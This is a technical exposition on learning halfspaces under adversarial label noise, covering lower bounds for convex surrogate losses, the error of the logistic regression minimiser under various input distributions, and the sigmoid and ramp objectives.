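This difference of two loss values is the turning force that the circle exerts on w, towards the halfspace that labels the circle. It is zero at t = 0 and never decreases as t grows. The argument does not differentiate ℓ, so it also covers losses with a kink, such as the hinge loss.

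The case α = 0 already shows most of the theorem. The near points then have β = 0 and exert no turning force, because D(0) = 0, while the far points have β = 90° and exert the full force D(r). No convex loss of this kind can therefore have its minimum at w\*. The misclassification error, by contrast, has a sharp corner at w\*, so turning by even a tiny α raises it by about α/π.

At a general angle α the near points pull back towards w\* and the far points pull on towards v. Write E[A; B] for the average of A counted only where B holds. As α increases, C changes at a rate of (N − F)/π, with

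N = E[D(‖x‖ sin α); ‖x‖ < Z] and F = E[D(‖x‖ cos α); ‖x‖ ≥ Z].

A minimiser needs N = F.

### Why the far points outweigh the near ones

The near points are far more numerous, so one might expect N to catch up with F almost at once. Convexity prevents this, because it limits how large D can be at small distances compared with large ones. Let 0 < t < T. The slope of a convex function between −ρt and ρt is at most its slope between −ρt and ρT:

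D(t)/(2ρt) ≤ [ℓ(ρT) − ℓ(−ρt)]/(ρ(T + t)).

Since ℓ is non-decreasing, replacing ℓ(−ρt) by ℓ(−ρT) can only increase the right-hand side. Hence

D(t) ≤ (2t/(T + t))·D(T) ≤ (2t/T)·D(T).

A point at a hundredth of the distance has at most a fiftieth of the turning force. This inequality fails for the sigmoid, which is not convex and for which D is at most 1 at any distance.

Set T = Z cos α and t = ‖x‖ sin α, with α below 45 degrees so that t < T. For the near points,

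N ≤ (2 tan α/Z)·E‖x‖·D(Z cos α).

Every far point has a force of at least D(Z cos α), and the far points make up a share 2ν, so F ≥ 2ν·D(Z cos α). The unknown factor D(Z cos α) appears on both sides and cancels, which is why the same noise works against every loss. The far points outweigh the near ones whenever

tan α < νZ/E‖x‖,

and no minimiser can lie at such an angle. For the Gaussian E‖x‖ = √(π/2) ≈ 1.253.

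With ν = 1% the excluded angles go up to 1.28 degrees. The hinge loss with a vector of length 1 shows the imbalance: at α = 1° the near points give N = 0.042 and the far points F = 0.082, so w keeps turning. Putting the limiting angle into the error formula gives the least error that any convex loss can reach on this noise:

| Share of wrong labels ν | Radius Z | Least angle | Least error |
|---|---|---|---|
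| 10⁻² | 2.80 | 1.28° | 1.7·ν |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.13 | 0.019° | 2.05·ν |
| 10⁻⁶ | 5.12 | 0.00023° | 2.3·ν |

For small ν the last column is about 1 + 0.254·Z, which grows like √log(1/ν), consistent with the theorem. These lower bounds cannot be raised much, because the minimiser of the hinge loss has an error of about 1.9·ν in the first row and 2.1·ν in the second. The logistic loss does worse than the hinge because its D(t) is exactly ρt, so it does not benefit from the factor of 2 in the inequality.

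Diakonikolas and colleagues wanted to establish the rate and did not try to get good constants. To exclude minimisers within an angle θ of w\*, their proof requires E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ ≥ Z] to exceed 24θ·E‖x‖. The resulting lower bound on the error, θ/π − opt, exceeds opt only when opt is smaller than 10^(−7000).

### The remaining cases

Suppose first that w is less than 90 degrees from w\*, on the side away from v. Then near and far points both pull w back in the same direction, so it can't be a minimiser. Vectors more than 90 degrees from w\* on either side have an error of at least ½ − ν, so the bound holds even if the minimiser is one of them.

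A second gap is that ℓ may be constant between −ρZ cos α and ρZ cos α. Then D(Z cos α) = 0, the comparison above reduces to 0 ≤ 0, and the near points exert no force. But a convex, non-decreasing function that isn't constant must eventually rise, and a Gaussian has inputs at every distance, so some far points still pull w towards v.

The zero vector needs separate treatment because it has no direction. If ℓ has a positive derivative at 0, then a small step from w = 0 along E[yx] lowers the loss, so zero is not a minimiser. Zero can minimise other losses, such as the Perceptron loss max(0, t), which is never negative and equals zero at w = 0. The classifier with w = 0 gives every input the same label and is wrong on half of them.

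Some losses have no minimiser. The unhinged loss 1 + t, which Long and Servedio examine, keeps decreasing as w grows in a good direction, so people minimise it over vectors of bounded length. The turning argument compares only vectors of the same length, so it covers this case too. Uniform random noise does not change the direction of the unhinged loss's minimiser, but this robustness depends on every label having the same chance of flipping. Far-point noise breaks that condition by concentrating flips where they affect the minimiser most.

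The theorem is stated for R^d, but the proof so far covers only the plane. Diakonikolas and colleagues treat the two-dimensional case as general without comment, and Jensen's inequality justifies this. Let the labels depend only on the projection of x onto the plane of w\* and v, with "near" and "far" measured in that plane. Write w as the sum of its projection w_P onto the plane and a remainder w_⊥. The remainder adds ⟨w_⊥, x⟩ to the score, and for Gaussian inputs this term has mean zero and is independent of the projection of x and the label. Adding an independent mean-zero term to the argument of a convex function cannot lower its average, so C(w) ≥ C(w_P). The inequality is strict if w_⊥ ≠ 0, unless ℓ is a straight line. A straight-line loss is the unhinged loss up to scale and a constant, and its minimiser over vectors of bounded length points along E[yx], which lies in the plane. All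 minimisers are therefore in the plane, and the bound holds in R^d with the same constants.

### Heavier tails do more damage

Apart from the numbers, the proof used only two facts about the Gaussian: its projection onto the plane looks the same in every direction, and it has inputs at every distance. For any other marginal with these properties, a minimiser must satisfy tan α ≥ νZ/E‖x‖, and for small ν its error is at least about

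ν·(1 + Z/(π·E‖x‖)).

The result now depends on Z, the distance beyond which a share 2ν of the inputs lies. An adversary who can mislabel only a small share of the inputs chooses the most distant ones, and the tail of the marginal determines how distant those are. Three isotropic examples show how much this distance can vary. In the last example, a ≈ 0.82.

| Density in the plane | Z grows like | Error is at least of order | ν = 10⁻² | ν = 10⁻⁴ | ν = 10⁻⁶ |
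|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | √log(1/ν) | opt·√log(1/opt) | 1.7·ν | 2.05·ν | 2.3·ν |
| Proportional to e^(−√3‖x‖), log-concave | log(1/ν) | opt·log(1/opt) | 1.9·ν | 2.7·ν | 3.5·ν |
| Proportional to (1 + ‖x‖/a)^(−5), tails of order s = 3 | ν^(−1/3) | opt^(2/3) | 2.4·ν | 9.2·ν | 41·ν |

All three marginals are well-behaved in the sense defined earlier. With one wrong label in a million, the floor is 2.3 millionths in the first row and 41 millionths in the last. As s approaches 2, the exponent 1 − 1/s approaches one half, and the guaranteed error approaches the order of √opt. Some losses cannot be used with the polynomial tail. The exponential loss, for example, has an infinite average there at every w except zero.

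The gap grows slowly with Gaussian inputs because the Gaussian tail is thin. Cutting ν from 10⁻² to 10⁻⁶ moves the radius only from 2.8 to 5.1, so the remaining wrong labels gain little leverage. An error floor of three times opt requires ν ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁴, and a floor of ten times opt requires ν ≈ 10⁻²⁷³. The ratio of the floor to opt eventually exceeds every constant, as ω(opt) requires, but no data set collected in practice will have Gaussian inputs and noise of this kind that raises the error floor to ten times opt.

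### How bad it can get with Gaussian inputs

A lower bound on the error does not limit how much larger the error could be under worse noise. With Gaussian inputs, the error is limited for at least one convex loss, the unhinged loss. Its minimiser over vectors of bounded length points in the direction of m = E[yx], the average of the inputs after each is multiplied by its label. Least squares gives the same direction. *Agnostically Learning Halfspaces* (Kalai, Klivans and colleagues, 2006) showed that essentially this averaging rule has error O(opt·√log(1/opt) + ε) when the inputs are uniform on a sphere, whatever the adversary does to the labels.

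With Gaussian inputs and correct labels, m would be √(2/π)·w\*, which has length 0.798. Each wrong label changes its own term in m by 2x, where x is the input. In any fixed direction u, the total change is therefore at most 2·opt times the average of |⟨u, x⟩| over the fraction opt of inputs where it is largest. For opt = 1%, this bound is 0.058, so m can tilt by at most arcsin(0.058/0.798), or 4.2 degrees. A tilt of that size changes the prediction on 2.3% of inputs, so the error is at most 1% + 2.3% = 3.3%. By the same calculation, the error is at most 4.3 times opt for opt = 10⁻⁴ and 5.1 times opt for opt = 10⁻⁶.

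So √log(1/opt) is the right rate for Gaussian inputs, and no proof could raise the lower bound by more than a constant factor. The shortfall is also limited. If the inputs are Gaussian, one label in a hundred is wrong and data is plentiful, plain averaging never has an error above 3.3%, while no monotone convex loss can guarantee an error below 1.7%.

### What the theorem rules out

The theorem covers one procedure, in which we choose a monotone convex loss, average it over the data with equal weights, and minimise the average over linear scores. It still applies after several common adjustments to this procedure.

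A penalty on the length of w, such as the squared norm in a support vector machine, does not help. Its gradient points along w, so it directly affects only the length of w, not its direction. Every minimiser of the penalised loss is either zero or outside the excluded angles. This argument doesn't extend to a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of w's entries, because that sum also depends on the direction of w.

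Using different losses for the two classes does not help either. Replacing (x, y) by (−x, −y) leaves the far-point noise unchanged, so using ℓ₁ on positive examples and ℓ₂ on negative ones gives the same objective as using (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂)/2 on all of them. This average is also convex and non-decreasing. By the same symmetry, shifting the boundary cannot lower the minimum of a single convex loss. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, found that asymmetric losses also fail on the points of Long and Servedio and can even do worse than a coin flip.

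The theorem does not formally cover losses that rise again for large positive margins. Its conclusion still holds for the squared loss, whose D(t) = 4ρt satisfies the key inequality. The absolute loss |1 + t| behaves differently, because its D(t) grows only up to t = 1/ρ and then stays at 2. On the far-point noise, where all the other losses fail, its minimiser has an error of about 1.6·ν however small ν becomes. But an adversary who knows that the learner will use this loss can still tilt the minimiser by an angle of order ν·√log(1/ν), the same rate as for the other losses, by flipping only the labels of inputs that have scores between −1 and 1 and reach furthest along v.

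### What it leaves open

The theorem does not rule out convex optimisation over richer classes of functions. Kalai and colleagues minimise the absolute loss over polynomials in x instead of linear functions, which is still a convex problem, and reach an error of opt + ε. They note that the hinge loss would also work. However, the number of examples they need grows with the degree of the polynomial. On the sphere, their bound is polynomial in d^(1/ε⁴), so at ε = 0.1 the exponent on the dimension is already of order 10,000. The learned classifier is also no longer a halfspace.

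Solving several convex problems in sequence can also get around this limitation. In *Agnostic Learnability of Halfspaces via Logistic Loss*, Ji, Ahn and colleagues (2022) note that earlier algorithms reach O(opt) + ε with about log(1/opt) rounds of convex minimisation. Their method needs only two rounds. It runs logistic regression, then minimises the Perceptron loss over a restricted set of vectors that keeps the solution away from zero. For well-behaved marginals with light tails, it guarantees O(opt·ln(1/opt)) + ε, which is not within a constant factor of opt.

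The theorem also doesn't cover learners that change the weights of the examples. In the plane, discarding every input beyond Z leaves only clean data. This is harder in high dimension, because "far" means far within a plane the learner doesn't know. With 100 Gaussian features, the squared length of an input averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14. At ν = 1% the far points average about 108, so length alone barely distinguishes them. Scaling every input to the same length has a similar weakness. It removes the extra influence of far points when d = 2, but a uniform point on a high-dimensional sphere, projected onto a plane and rescaled, is again close to Gaussian.

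Mansour and colleagues attribute the failure on Long and Servedio's points to the linear class rather than to convexity. They kept the convex losses and the boosting scheme but replaced linear scores with richer models, such as decision trees, and recovered the best possible predictor at every noise level. Richer models do not fix the problem under the far-point noise, because a rich enough model learns the wrong labels too, as it does under other adversarial noise.

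Polynomial-time algorithms with error O(opt) + ε have existed for years for homogeneous halfspaces under isotropic log-concave marginals, so the problem itself does not force an error of ω(opt). *Proper Agnostic Learning of Affine Halfspaces under Log-Concave Marginals* now gives such a guarantee for affine halfspaces under every full-dimensional log-concave marginal. Whether convex surrogates fall short also depends on the kind of output. Diakonikolas and colleagues contrast their theorem with the task of fitting max(0, ⟨w, x⟩), the rectified linear unit of neural networks, to noisy data, where a convex surrogate does achieve O(opt) + ε on well-behaved inputs.

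## How much logistic regression loses

Far-point noise sets a minimum error for every convex loss. For logistic regression, the most widely used convex method, we can also work out the minimiser's direction. When the inputs are rotation-symmetric, the minimiser points along a simple average of the data, so its error is easy to calculate for any pattern of noise. Without that symmetry, the error can be much larger, of order √opt, and correctly labelled inputs then cause much of it.

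### The direction of the minimiser

The logistic loss of a margin z splits into two parts:

ln(1 + e^(−z)) = −z/2 + ln(2 cosh(z/2)).

Flipping a label changes the sign of z. This leaves the cosh part unchanged, because cosh is an even function, so the label matters only through −z/2. Averaging over the data and differentiating gives

∇C(w) = −½·E[yx] + ½·E[x·tanh(⟨w, x⟩/2)].

Now suppose that the marginal is rotation-symmetric. Take any input x and reverse the part of it that is perpendicular to w. The new input has the same score ⟨w, x⟩ and is just as likely as the old one, so the perpendicular parts cancel in the second average. That average is therefore a positive multiple of w, and the gradient can vanish only if w points exactly along

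m = E[yx],

the average of the signed inputs, which also gives the direction for plain averaging and least squares.

The labels also determine the length ρ of w, which solves E[x₁·tanh(ρx₁/2)] = ‖m‖, where x₁ is one coordinate of x. As ρ grows, the left-hand side rises from 0 towards E|x₁|, which is the length of m when every label is correct. Correct labels therefore give no finite minimiser, and w grows without bound in the right direction. Wrong labels shorten m, which makes the minimiser finite. With Gaussian inputs and 1% far-point noise, for example, its length is 5.5.

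These results apply to the whole distribution. A finite sample is never exactly rotation-symmetric, so averaging and logistic regression give different answers on it. With 10,000 correctly labelled examples in ten dimensions, the sample average is typically about two degrees from the true direction, while logistic regression separates the sample and gets much closer.

Learning theorists call the entries of E[yx] the Chow parameters. According to *Efficient Testable Learning of General Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2024), the earlier algorithms that learn shifted halfspaces from Gaussian inputs with dimension-independent error all estimate these parameters at some point.

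### Noise that turns the minimiser and noise that does not

As with plain averaging, a wrong label on the input x changes its term in m by 2x. The part of x along the best boundary turns m, and the part along w\* shortens it. One wrong label at distance 3 along the boundary turns m as much as 30 wrong labels at distance 0.1, even though the misclassification error counts 30 times as many mistakes in the second case.

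Random label noise often doesn't change the direction a learner estimates. Plan and Vershynin (2012), in *Robust 1-bit compressed sensing and sparse logistic regression*, studied Gaussian inputs x with random labels y whose mean, θ(⟨w\*, x⟩), depends only on the score. The usual logistic model has θ(z) = tanh(z/2), and clean labels have θ(z) = sign(z). In each case E[yx] = λw\*, where λ = E[θ(g)g] for a standard normal g. Noise lowers λ from its maximum of √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, which shortens the vector without changing its direction. The learner can estimate this direction without knowing θ, even if each label flips with a probability close to one half.

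Massart noise can break this pattern, because the flip probability may vary along the boundary. Let v be a unit vector perpendicular to w\*. Suppose a label flips with probability 30% if the true label and ⟨v, x⟩ have opposite signs, and never otherwise. Then m has components 0.7 × 0.798 along w\* and 0.3 × 0.798 along v, so the logistic minimiser is 23 degrees from w\*. It errs on 20% of the data, compared with 15% for the true halfspace.

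### The error on far-point noise

The formula for m gives the exact error on the far-point noise, where w\* labels the inputs within radius Z and a perpendicular vector v labels those beyond it. On a circle of radius r that a unit vector u labels, the average of yx is (2r/π)·u. Adding up the circles gives

m = (2/π)·(E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ < Z]·w\* + E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ ≥ Z]·v),

so the angle α between the minimiser and w\* satisfies

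tan α = E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ ≥ Z] / E[‖x‖; ‖x‖ < Z].

For a Gaussian in the plane, the numerator is Z·e^(−Z²/2) + √(2π)·Pr[g ≥ Z], and the numerator and denominator add up to √(π/2) ≈ 1.253. At ν = 1%, the radius Z is 2.80, the numerator is 0.0624 and the denominator is 1.191, so the angle α is 3.0 degrees. The earlier formula, ν + (α/π)(1 − 4ν), gives an error of 2.6%.

| Share of wrong labels ν | Angle | Error of the logistic minimiser | As a multiple of ν | Minimum for any convex loss on this noise | Most that any noise can do to the logistic minimiser |
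|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 3.0° | 0.026 | 2.6 | 1.7·ν | 3.3·ν |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.040° | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 2.05·ν | 4.2·ν |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.00049° | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.7 | 2.3·ν | 5.0·ν |

### The worst case for Gaussian inputs

The last column of the table tightens the earlier bound for plain averaging, which also holds for logistic regression because both methods point along m. Let y\* be the label that w\* assigns and v a unit vector perpendicular to w\*. For Gaussian inputs, y\*⟨v, x⟩ is a standard normal variable, and flipping a label turns m towards v only where this variable is negative. An adversary who can flip a share ν of the labels does best by choosing those where it is most negative. If q is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability ν, the total change along v is at most twice the normal density at q,

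2·e^(−q²/2)/√(2π).

At ν = 1%, q is 2.33 and the change is at most 0.053. The wrong labels can also shorten the component of m along w\* from 0.798 to as little as 0.740. So tan α ≤ 0.053/0.740, which means α is at most 4.1 degrees, slightly less than the earlier 4.2.

An adversary can nearly reach this limit. Flipping exactly the labels with y\*⟨v, x⟩ < −q gives the logistic minimiser an error of 2.9% at ν = 1%. In the other two rows of the table, the same noise comes within 1% of the limit. It does more damage than the far-point noise because every flipped label pushes m towards v, and the adversary flips the labels of the inputs that lie furthest in that direction.

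For small ν, the normal density at q is about νq, and q grows like √(2 ln(1/ν)), so the logistic minimiser's worst error is of order opt·√log(1/opt). This is the same rate as in the lower bound of Diakonikolas and colleagues.

The calculation also works for other rotation-symmetric marginals if we replace the normal tail with theirs. It gives upper bounds of order opt·log(1/opt) for exponential tails and opt^(1−1/s) for tails of order s, which match the lower bounds for all convex losses. On these marginals, switching from logistic regression to another monotone convex loss can therefore reduce the worst-case error by at most a constant factor.

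If the inputs are rotation-symmetric and bounded, with ‖x‖ ≤ B, then mislabelling a fraction ν of them changes m by at most 2Bν, so the error is O(opt). This is consistent with the lower bound for convex losses, because the proof of that bound requires inputs at every distance from the origin.

### A guarantee without symmetry

Real inputs are rarely rotation-symmetric. Without that symmetry, the term E[x·tanh(⟨w, x⟩/2)] is generally not parallel to w, so the minimiser need not point along m. Frei, Cao and Gu (2020) gave the first guarantee for ordinary gradient descent on the logistic or hinge loss in this setting, in *Agnostic Learning of Halfspaces with Gradient Descent via Soft Margins*. For inputs with light tails and bounded density in every direction, they proved an error bound of Õ(√opt) + ε, where the tilde hides logarithmic factors.

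Their proof requires only a bound on the probability that an input lies close to the best boundary. A soft margin is a function that bounds Pr[|⟨w\*, x⟩| ≤ γ] for each distance γ, where w\* has length 1. If the density of ⟨w\*, x⟩ is at most U, then 2Uγ is such a bound. A hard margin would require this probability to be zero for small γ.

Take the vector V·w\*, which has the best direction and length V, and suppose that ‖x‖ ≤ B. Its average logistic loss is at most

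(1 + VB)·opt + Pr[|⟨w\*, x⟩| ≤ γ] + ln(1 + e^(−Vγ)).

The wrongly labelled inputs contribute at most (1 + VB)·opt, since none has a margin below −VB. Correctly labelled inputs within γ of the boundary each have a loss of at most ln 2, which is less than 1. The remaining inputs have a margin above Vγ, so their loss is at most the last term.

A larger V reduces the loss on correct labels but increases it on wrong ones. Up to logarithmic factors, the best compromise is V ≈ 1/√opt and γ ≈ √opt, which makes the sum of order √opt. Gradient descent on a convex loss gets close to the minimum, so its average loss is also of order √opt. Every misclassified example has a loss of at least ln 2, so the error is at most the average loss divided by ln 2.

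The method's guarantee depends on the margin of the data. If the soft margin shrinks like γ^p, the exponent of opt in the guarantee becomes p/(1 + p), which is one half for p = 1 and approaches 1 as p grows. With a hard margin γ, the bound is of order opt/γ up to a logarithm, and earlier lower bounds show that this is nearly optimal. The guarantee also depends on the slope of the loss. With the exponential loss, the wrong labels could contribute e^(VB)·opt instead of VB·opt, so the argument would give a much weaker guarantee.

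The bound can be very loose. For inputs uniform on a disc of radius 2, with opt = 0.01%, the best choice of V and γ gives a loss of at most 0.057 and hence an error of at most 8.2%. But this marginal is rotation-symmetric, so the formula for m applies and limits the minimiser's error to 0.025%.

The weak step is bounding the error by the loss. With Gaussian inputs and 1% far-point noise, the minimum logistic loss is 0.22. Dividing by ln 2 gives an error bound of 32%, but the minimiser misclassifies only 2.6% of the data. Much of the loss comes from correctly labelled inputs near the boundary and from a few wrongly labelled inputs with large margins, and neither group adds many mistakes. Proving a better rate requires examining the minimiser's direction, as the symmetric argument does.

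### Where the square root is real

Frei and colleagues noted a large gap between their √opt upper bound and the known lower bound, and asked which could be improved. Ji and colleagues answered with a well-behaved marginal on which the minimiser of the logistic loss has error at least √opt/(60π), for every opt up to 1%. So the square root is the correct rate if the marginal is assumed only to be well-behaved and light-tailed.

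Their distribution lies in the plane, and w\* = (1, 0) is the best halfspace. It has four parts:

| Part | Location | Labels | Share of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Two small squares centred at (0.71, −0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71) | All wrong | opt |
| Strips | 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ √opt with 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ 1, and the reflection through the origin | All correct | 2√opt |
| Counterweights | Two small squares centred at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) | All correct | About ⅔√opt |
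| Disc | Spread evenly over the unit disc | All correct | The rest |

The counterweights are there to give the two coordinates equal variance. The strips and the noise do the damage together.

The strips touch the best boundary, so w\* classifies the inputs in them correctly but with small margins. These inputs lie only in the upper right and the lower left, so turning w upwards, towards (0, 1), raises their scores and reduces their loss. A longer w would also reduce their loss, but the wrongly labelled squares add at least (r/2)·opt to the loss of a vector of length r that points close to w\*. A vector of length 3/√opt along w\* has a total loss of at most 5√opt, so a minimiser that points close to w\* cannot be longer than 10/√opt. At that length, the inputs in the strips still have scores low enough for their loss to matter.

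Ji and colleagues then compare the forces on w. When w is at most √opt/30 radians from w\*, the strips pull it upwards with a force of at least √opt/30. The noise also pulls it upwards, while the disc and the counterweights each pull it back with a force of less than √opt/60. The gradient therefore cannot be zero in this range, so the minimiser is more than √opt/30 radians from w\*. It misclassifies the corresponding wedge of the disc, and the disc holds more than half of the data.

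Here the wrong labels mainly limit the length of w, and most of the error in its direction comes from correctly labelled inputs near the boundary. Without the noise, w could grow without limit and its direction would approach w\*. Under far-point noise, by contrast, wrong labels on distant inputs turn the minimiser away from w\*.

The stated bound exceeds opt only when opt is below 1/(60π)², or about 2.8 × 10⁻⁵. At opt = 10⁻⁶, it guarantees an error of at least 5.3 times opt, but the constants in the proof are loose. Solving for the minimiser numerically in the limit of small opt gives an angle of about 0.85·√opt and an error of about 0.27·√opt. At opt = 10⁻⁶, the error is therefore about 270 times opt, compared with 3.7 times opt for Gaussian inputs with far-point noise.

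### What a smooth density restores

The density in this example jumps from about 0.3 to 1.3 at the edge of each strip, and one of these edges runs along the best boundary. Ji and colleagues showed that ruling out such jumps brings the error back to nearly O(opt). They project the marginal onto any plane, write its density p(r, θ) in polar coordinates, and require that

|p(r, θ) − p(r, θ′)| ≤ κ(r)·|θ − θ′|

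for some function κ. This radial Lipschitz condition limits how fast the density can change as one moves around a circle. A rotation-symmetric marginal satisfies it with κ = 0. If the density in the plane changes by at most λ per unit of distance, then κ(r) = λr will do.

Let C_κ be the integral of κ(r) from 0 to B, where B bounds the length of the inputs. For well-behaved marginals that meet the condition, the logistic minimiser has error O((1 + C_κ)·opt). For unbounded inputs with sub-exponential tails, the upper limit of the integral is instead of order log(1/opt), and the error is O((1 + C_κ)·opt·log(1/opt)). With a Lipschitz density, this C_κ is at most of order log²(1/opt), so the error is still Õ(opt).

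The proof compares the minimiser w with the vector w̄ that has the same length but points along w\*. Let θ be the angle between them. The difference in their losses, C(w) − C(w̄), is a sum of three terms:

- The noise term is the effect of replacing the labels of w\* by the actual ones. Flipping a label changes the logistic loss by exactly the size of the score, so this term is at most B·‖w‖·θ·opt in size.
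- The turning term is the extra loss that w has on clean labels because it puts the wedge between the two boundaries on the wrong side. It is at least c·‖w‖·θ², where c = 4R³/(3π²U) and R and U are the constants of the well-behaved marginal.
- The asymmetry term is E[ln(1 + e^(−|⟨w, x⟩|))] − E[ln(1 + e^(−|⟨w̄, x⟩|))]. It compares how many inputs lie close to each of the two boundaries, and is at most 12·C_κ·θ/‖w‖ in size.

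Since w is the minimiser, the sum cannot be positive. The turning term is therefore no larger than the sizes of the other two combined, and dividing by ‖w‖·θ gives

c·θ ≤ B·opt + 12·C_κ/‖w‖².

The proof still needs a lower bound on ‖w‖. The minimiser's loss is at most of order √opt, by the same trade-off over V as before. If ‖w‖ is above 2/R, the loss is also at least R/(U·‖w‖), because some inputs always lie near the boundary of w. So ‖w‖ is at least of order 1/√opt. The last term is therefore at most of order C_κ·opt, and θ is O((1 + C_κ)·opt).

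Without the Lipschitz condition, the asymmetry term can be as large as 12U/‖w‖ however small θ is. The inequality then allows θ to be of order 1/‖w‖, or √opt, which is the rate of Frei and colleagues. For rotation-symmetric marginals the asymmetry term is zero because w and w̄ have the same length. It is also zero for the Perceptron loss on any marginal, which is why Ji and colleagues use that loss in the second of their method's two rounds.

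They describe the Lipschitz condition as very mild. This is true for a fixed smooth density, because C_κ stays constant or grows only logarithmically as opt goes to zero. For a given data set, however, the size of C_κ matters. If the density rises and falls smoothly across a strip of width √opt, its slope is of order 1/√opt. C_κ is then of order 1/√opt too, and the guarantee is again only √opt. At opt = 1%, such a strip is a tenth of a unit wide, so moderately fine structure near the boundary is enough to weaken the bound. The theorem also does not cover some simple marginals, such as the uniform distribution on a square, whose density drops abruptly to zero at the edges.

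Gradient descent achieves nearly the same error as the exact minimiser. For bounded inputs, Ji and colleagues keep w within a ball of radius 1/√ε and reach an error of O((1 + C_κ)(opt + ε)) with about 1/ε⁴ examples and 1/ε^(5/2) steps.

The table below gives the rates for the logistic minimiser, up to constant factors. The lower bounds hold for some marginal of the stated kind and some pattern of wrong labels, and the upper bounds hold for all such marginals and patterns. In the last row, every input is at least a distance γ from the best boundary.

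| Inputs | Lower bound on the worst error | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | opt·√log(1/opt) | opt·√log(1/opt) |
| Rotation-symmetric, exponential tails | opt·log(1/opt) | opt·log(1/opt) |
| Rotation-symmetric, tails of order s > 2 | opt^(1−1/s) | opt^(1−1/s) |
| Well-behaved, radially Lipschitz, bounded | opt | (1 + C_κ)·opt |
| Well-behaved, radially Lipschitz, sub-exponential | opt·log(1/opt) | (1 + C_κ)·opt·log(1/opt) |
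| Well-behaved, bounded | √opt | √opt |
| Well-behaved, sub-exponential | √opt | √(opt·log(1/opt)) |
| Bounded, with a hard margin γ | opt/γ | opt·log(1/opt)/γ |

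## The sigmoid objective and how wide to make it

Under a convex loss, a wrongly labelled input far from the boundary moves w at least as much as one close to it, which makes convex losses vulnerable to far-point noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues replace the convex loss with a smooth step that is nearly flat except close to the boundary. Its only parameter is its width σ. Under far-point noise, narrowing the step reduces the error almost to opt. But if the step is too narrow, an adversary can make gradient descent stop at a halfspace that misclassifies a quarter of the data.

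### A smooth count of mistakes

The sigmoid objective is

L_σ(w) = E[S_σ(−y⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖)], where S_σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t/σ)).

An example on the boundary adds ½ to the average, one far on the correct side adds almost 0, and one far on the wrong side adds almost 1. With σ = 0.1, a correctly classified example adds 0.27 at distance 0.1 from the boundary and 0.018 at distance 0.4. L_σ(w) is the error rate that w would have if we added a logistic random variable z of scale σ to every signed distance t, because Pr[z < −t] = S_σ(−t).

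Dividing by ‖w‖ keeps the width at the chosen σ. Without the division, a vector of length 10 with σ = 1 gives the same objective as a unit vector with σ = 0.1, so the effective width is σ/‖w‖ and changes during training. On clean data, lengthening a vector that points the right way always lowers the undivided objective, so gradient descent would keep narrowing the sigmoid. With the division, length has no effect and we can fix it at 1. Diakonikolas and colleagues rescale w to unit length after every update, which also keeps w away from 0, where the gradient changes very fast.

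### How hard each example pulls

Write h = ⟨w, x⟩/‖w‖ for the signed distance of x from the boundary. The chain rule gives −S′_σ(−yh)·y·∇h as the gradient for one example. The derivative

S′_σ(t) = (1/σ)·e^(−|t|/σ)/(1 + e^(−|t|/σ))²

is the same at t and −t, so the label drops out of it. At unit length, ∇h = x − ⟨w, x⟩w, which is the part of x that lies along the boundary. Calling this part x_∥, we get

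∇L_σ(w) = −E[S′_σ(⟨w, x⟩)·y·x_∥].

This resembles the average E[yx] that logistic regression follows on rotation-symmetric inputs, but it weights each example by S′_σ evaluated at the example's distance from the current boundary. For a unit vector w, the table compares this weight with −φ′(z), the corresponding weight under a convex surrogate.

| Margin z | Exponential | Hinge | Logistic | Sigmoid, σ = 1 | Sigmoid, σ = 0.1 |
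|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 20.1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.045 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| −1 | 2.7 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.20 | 0.0005 |
| −0.1 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |

The same is true of boosting. Li and Bradic (2015), in *Boosting in the presence of outliers*, attributed AdaBoost's sensitivity to outliers to the unbounded weights that the exponential loss puts on misclassified examples. They found that capping the weights is not enough to remove outliers. The weight has to fall towards zero for badly misclassified examples, which does not happen with the hinge and logistic losses.

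The weight also falls for correctly labelled examples that w gets badly wrong. *A Tunable Loss Function for Binary Classification* (2019) criticizes the sigmoid loss for this, because its gradient vanishes at most margins. For halfspaces on well-behaved inputs, though, the examples near the boundary of w are usually enough to correct it. Suppose the labels are clean and w is at an angle α from w\*. Let x₁ be the coordinate along the boundary of w, in the direction of w\*, and x₂ the distance from that boundary. An input close to the boundary of w but far from the origin has the label sign(x₁), so y·x₁ = |x₁| and the example turns w towards w\*. Only inputs with |x₁| < |x₂|/tan α can turn it the other way. Diakonikolas and colleagues show in their Massart paper that these inputs make up a small part of a narrow band, because a density bounded above cannot concentrate there.

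The weight shrinks only with distance from the boundary, so an input that is close to the boundary but far out along it keeps its full contribution to the gradient, which is proportional to |x₁|.

### The ramp

A straight ramp does nearly the same job with simpler formulas. It equals 0 for t < −σ/2, rises as t/σ + ½, and equals 1 for t > σ/2. Its derivative is 1/σ inside a band of total width σ and zero outside, so the gradient of the ramp objective at unit length is

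−(1/σ)·E[y·x_∥; |⟨w, x⟩| ≤ σ/2].

The ramp gives equal weight to every example in the band and none to the rest. A ramp of width 0.4 is as steep at its centre as a sigmoid of width 0.1. Support vector machines also use a version of the ramp. According to *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026), this version makes them more robust to outliers and reduces the number of support vectors, the examples on which the solution depends.

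The ramp has two corners, so on a finite sample the gradient jumps whenever an example enters or leaves the band. The standard guarantees that gradient descent reaches a nearly stationary point require a gradient that changes at a limited rate. Diakonikolas and colleagues therefore use the ramp only to explain their argument and switch to the sigmoid for the algorithm. They remark that several other smooth curves would work. *On the Convergence of A Family of Robust Losses* (2016) similarly replaces the ramp with a reversed sigmoid fitted to it, so that stochastic gradient descent can optimise the loss.

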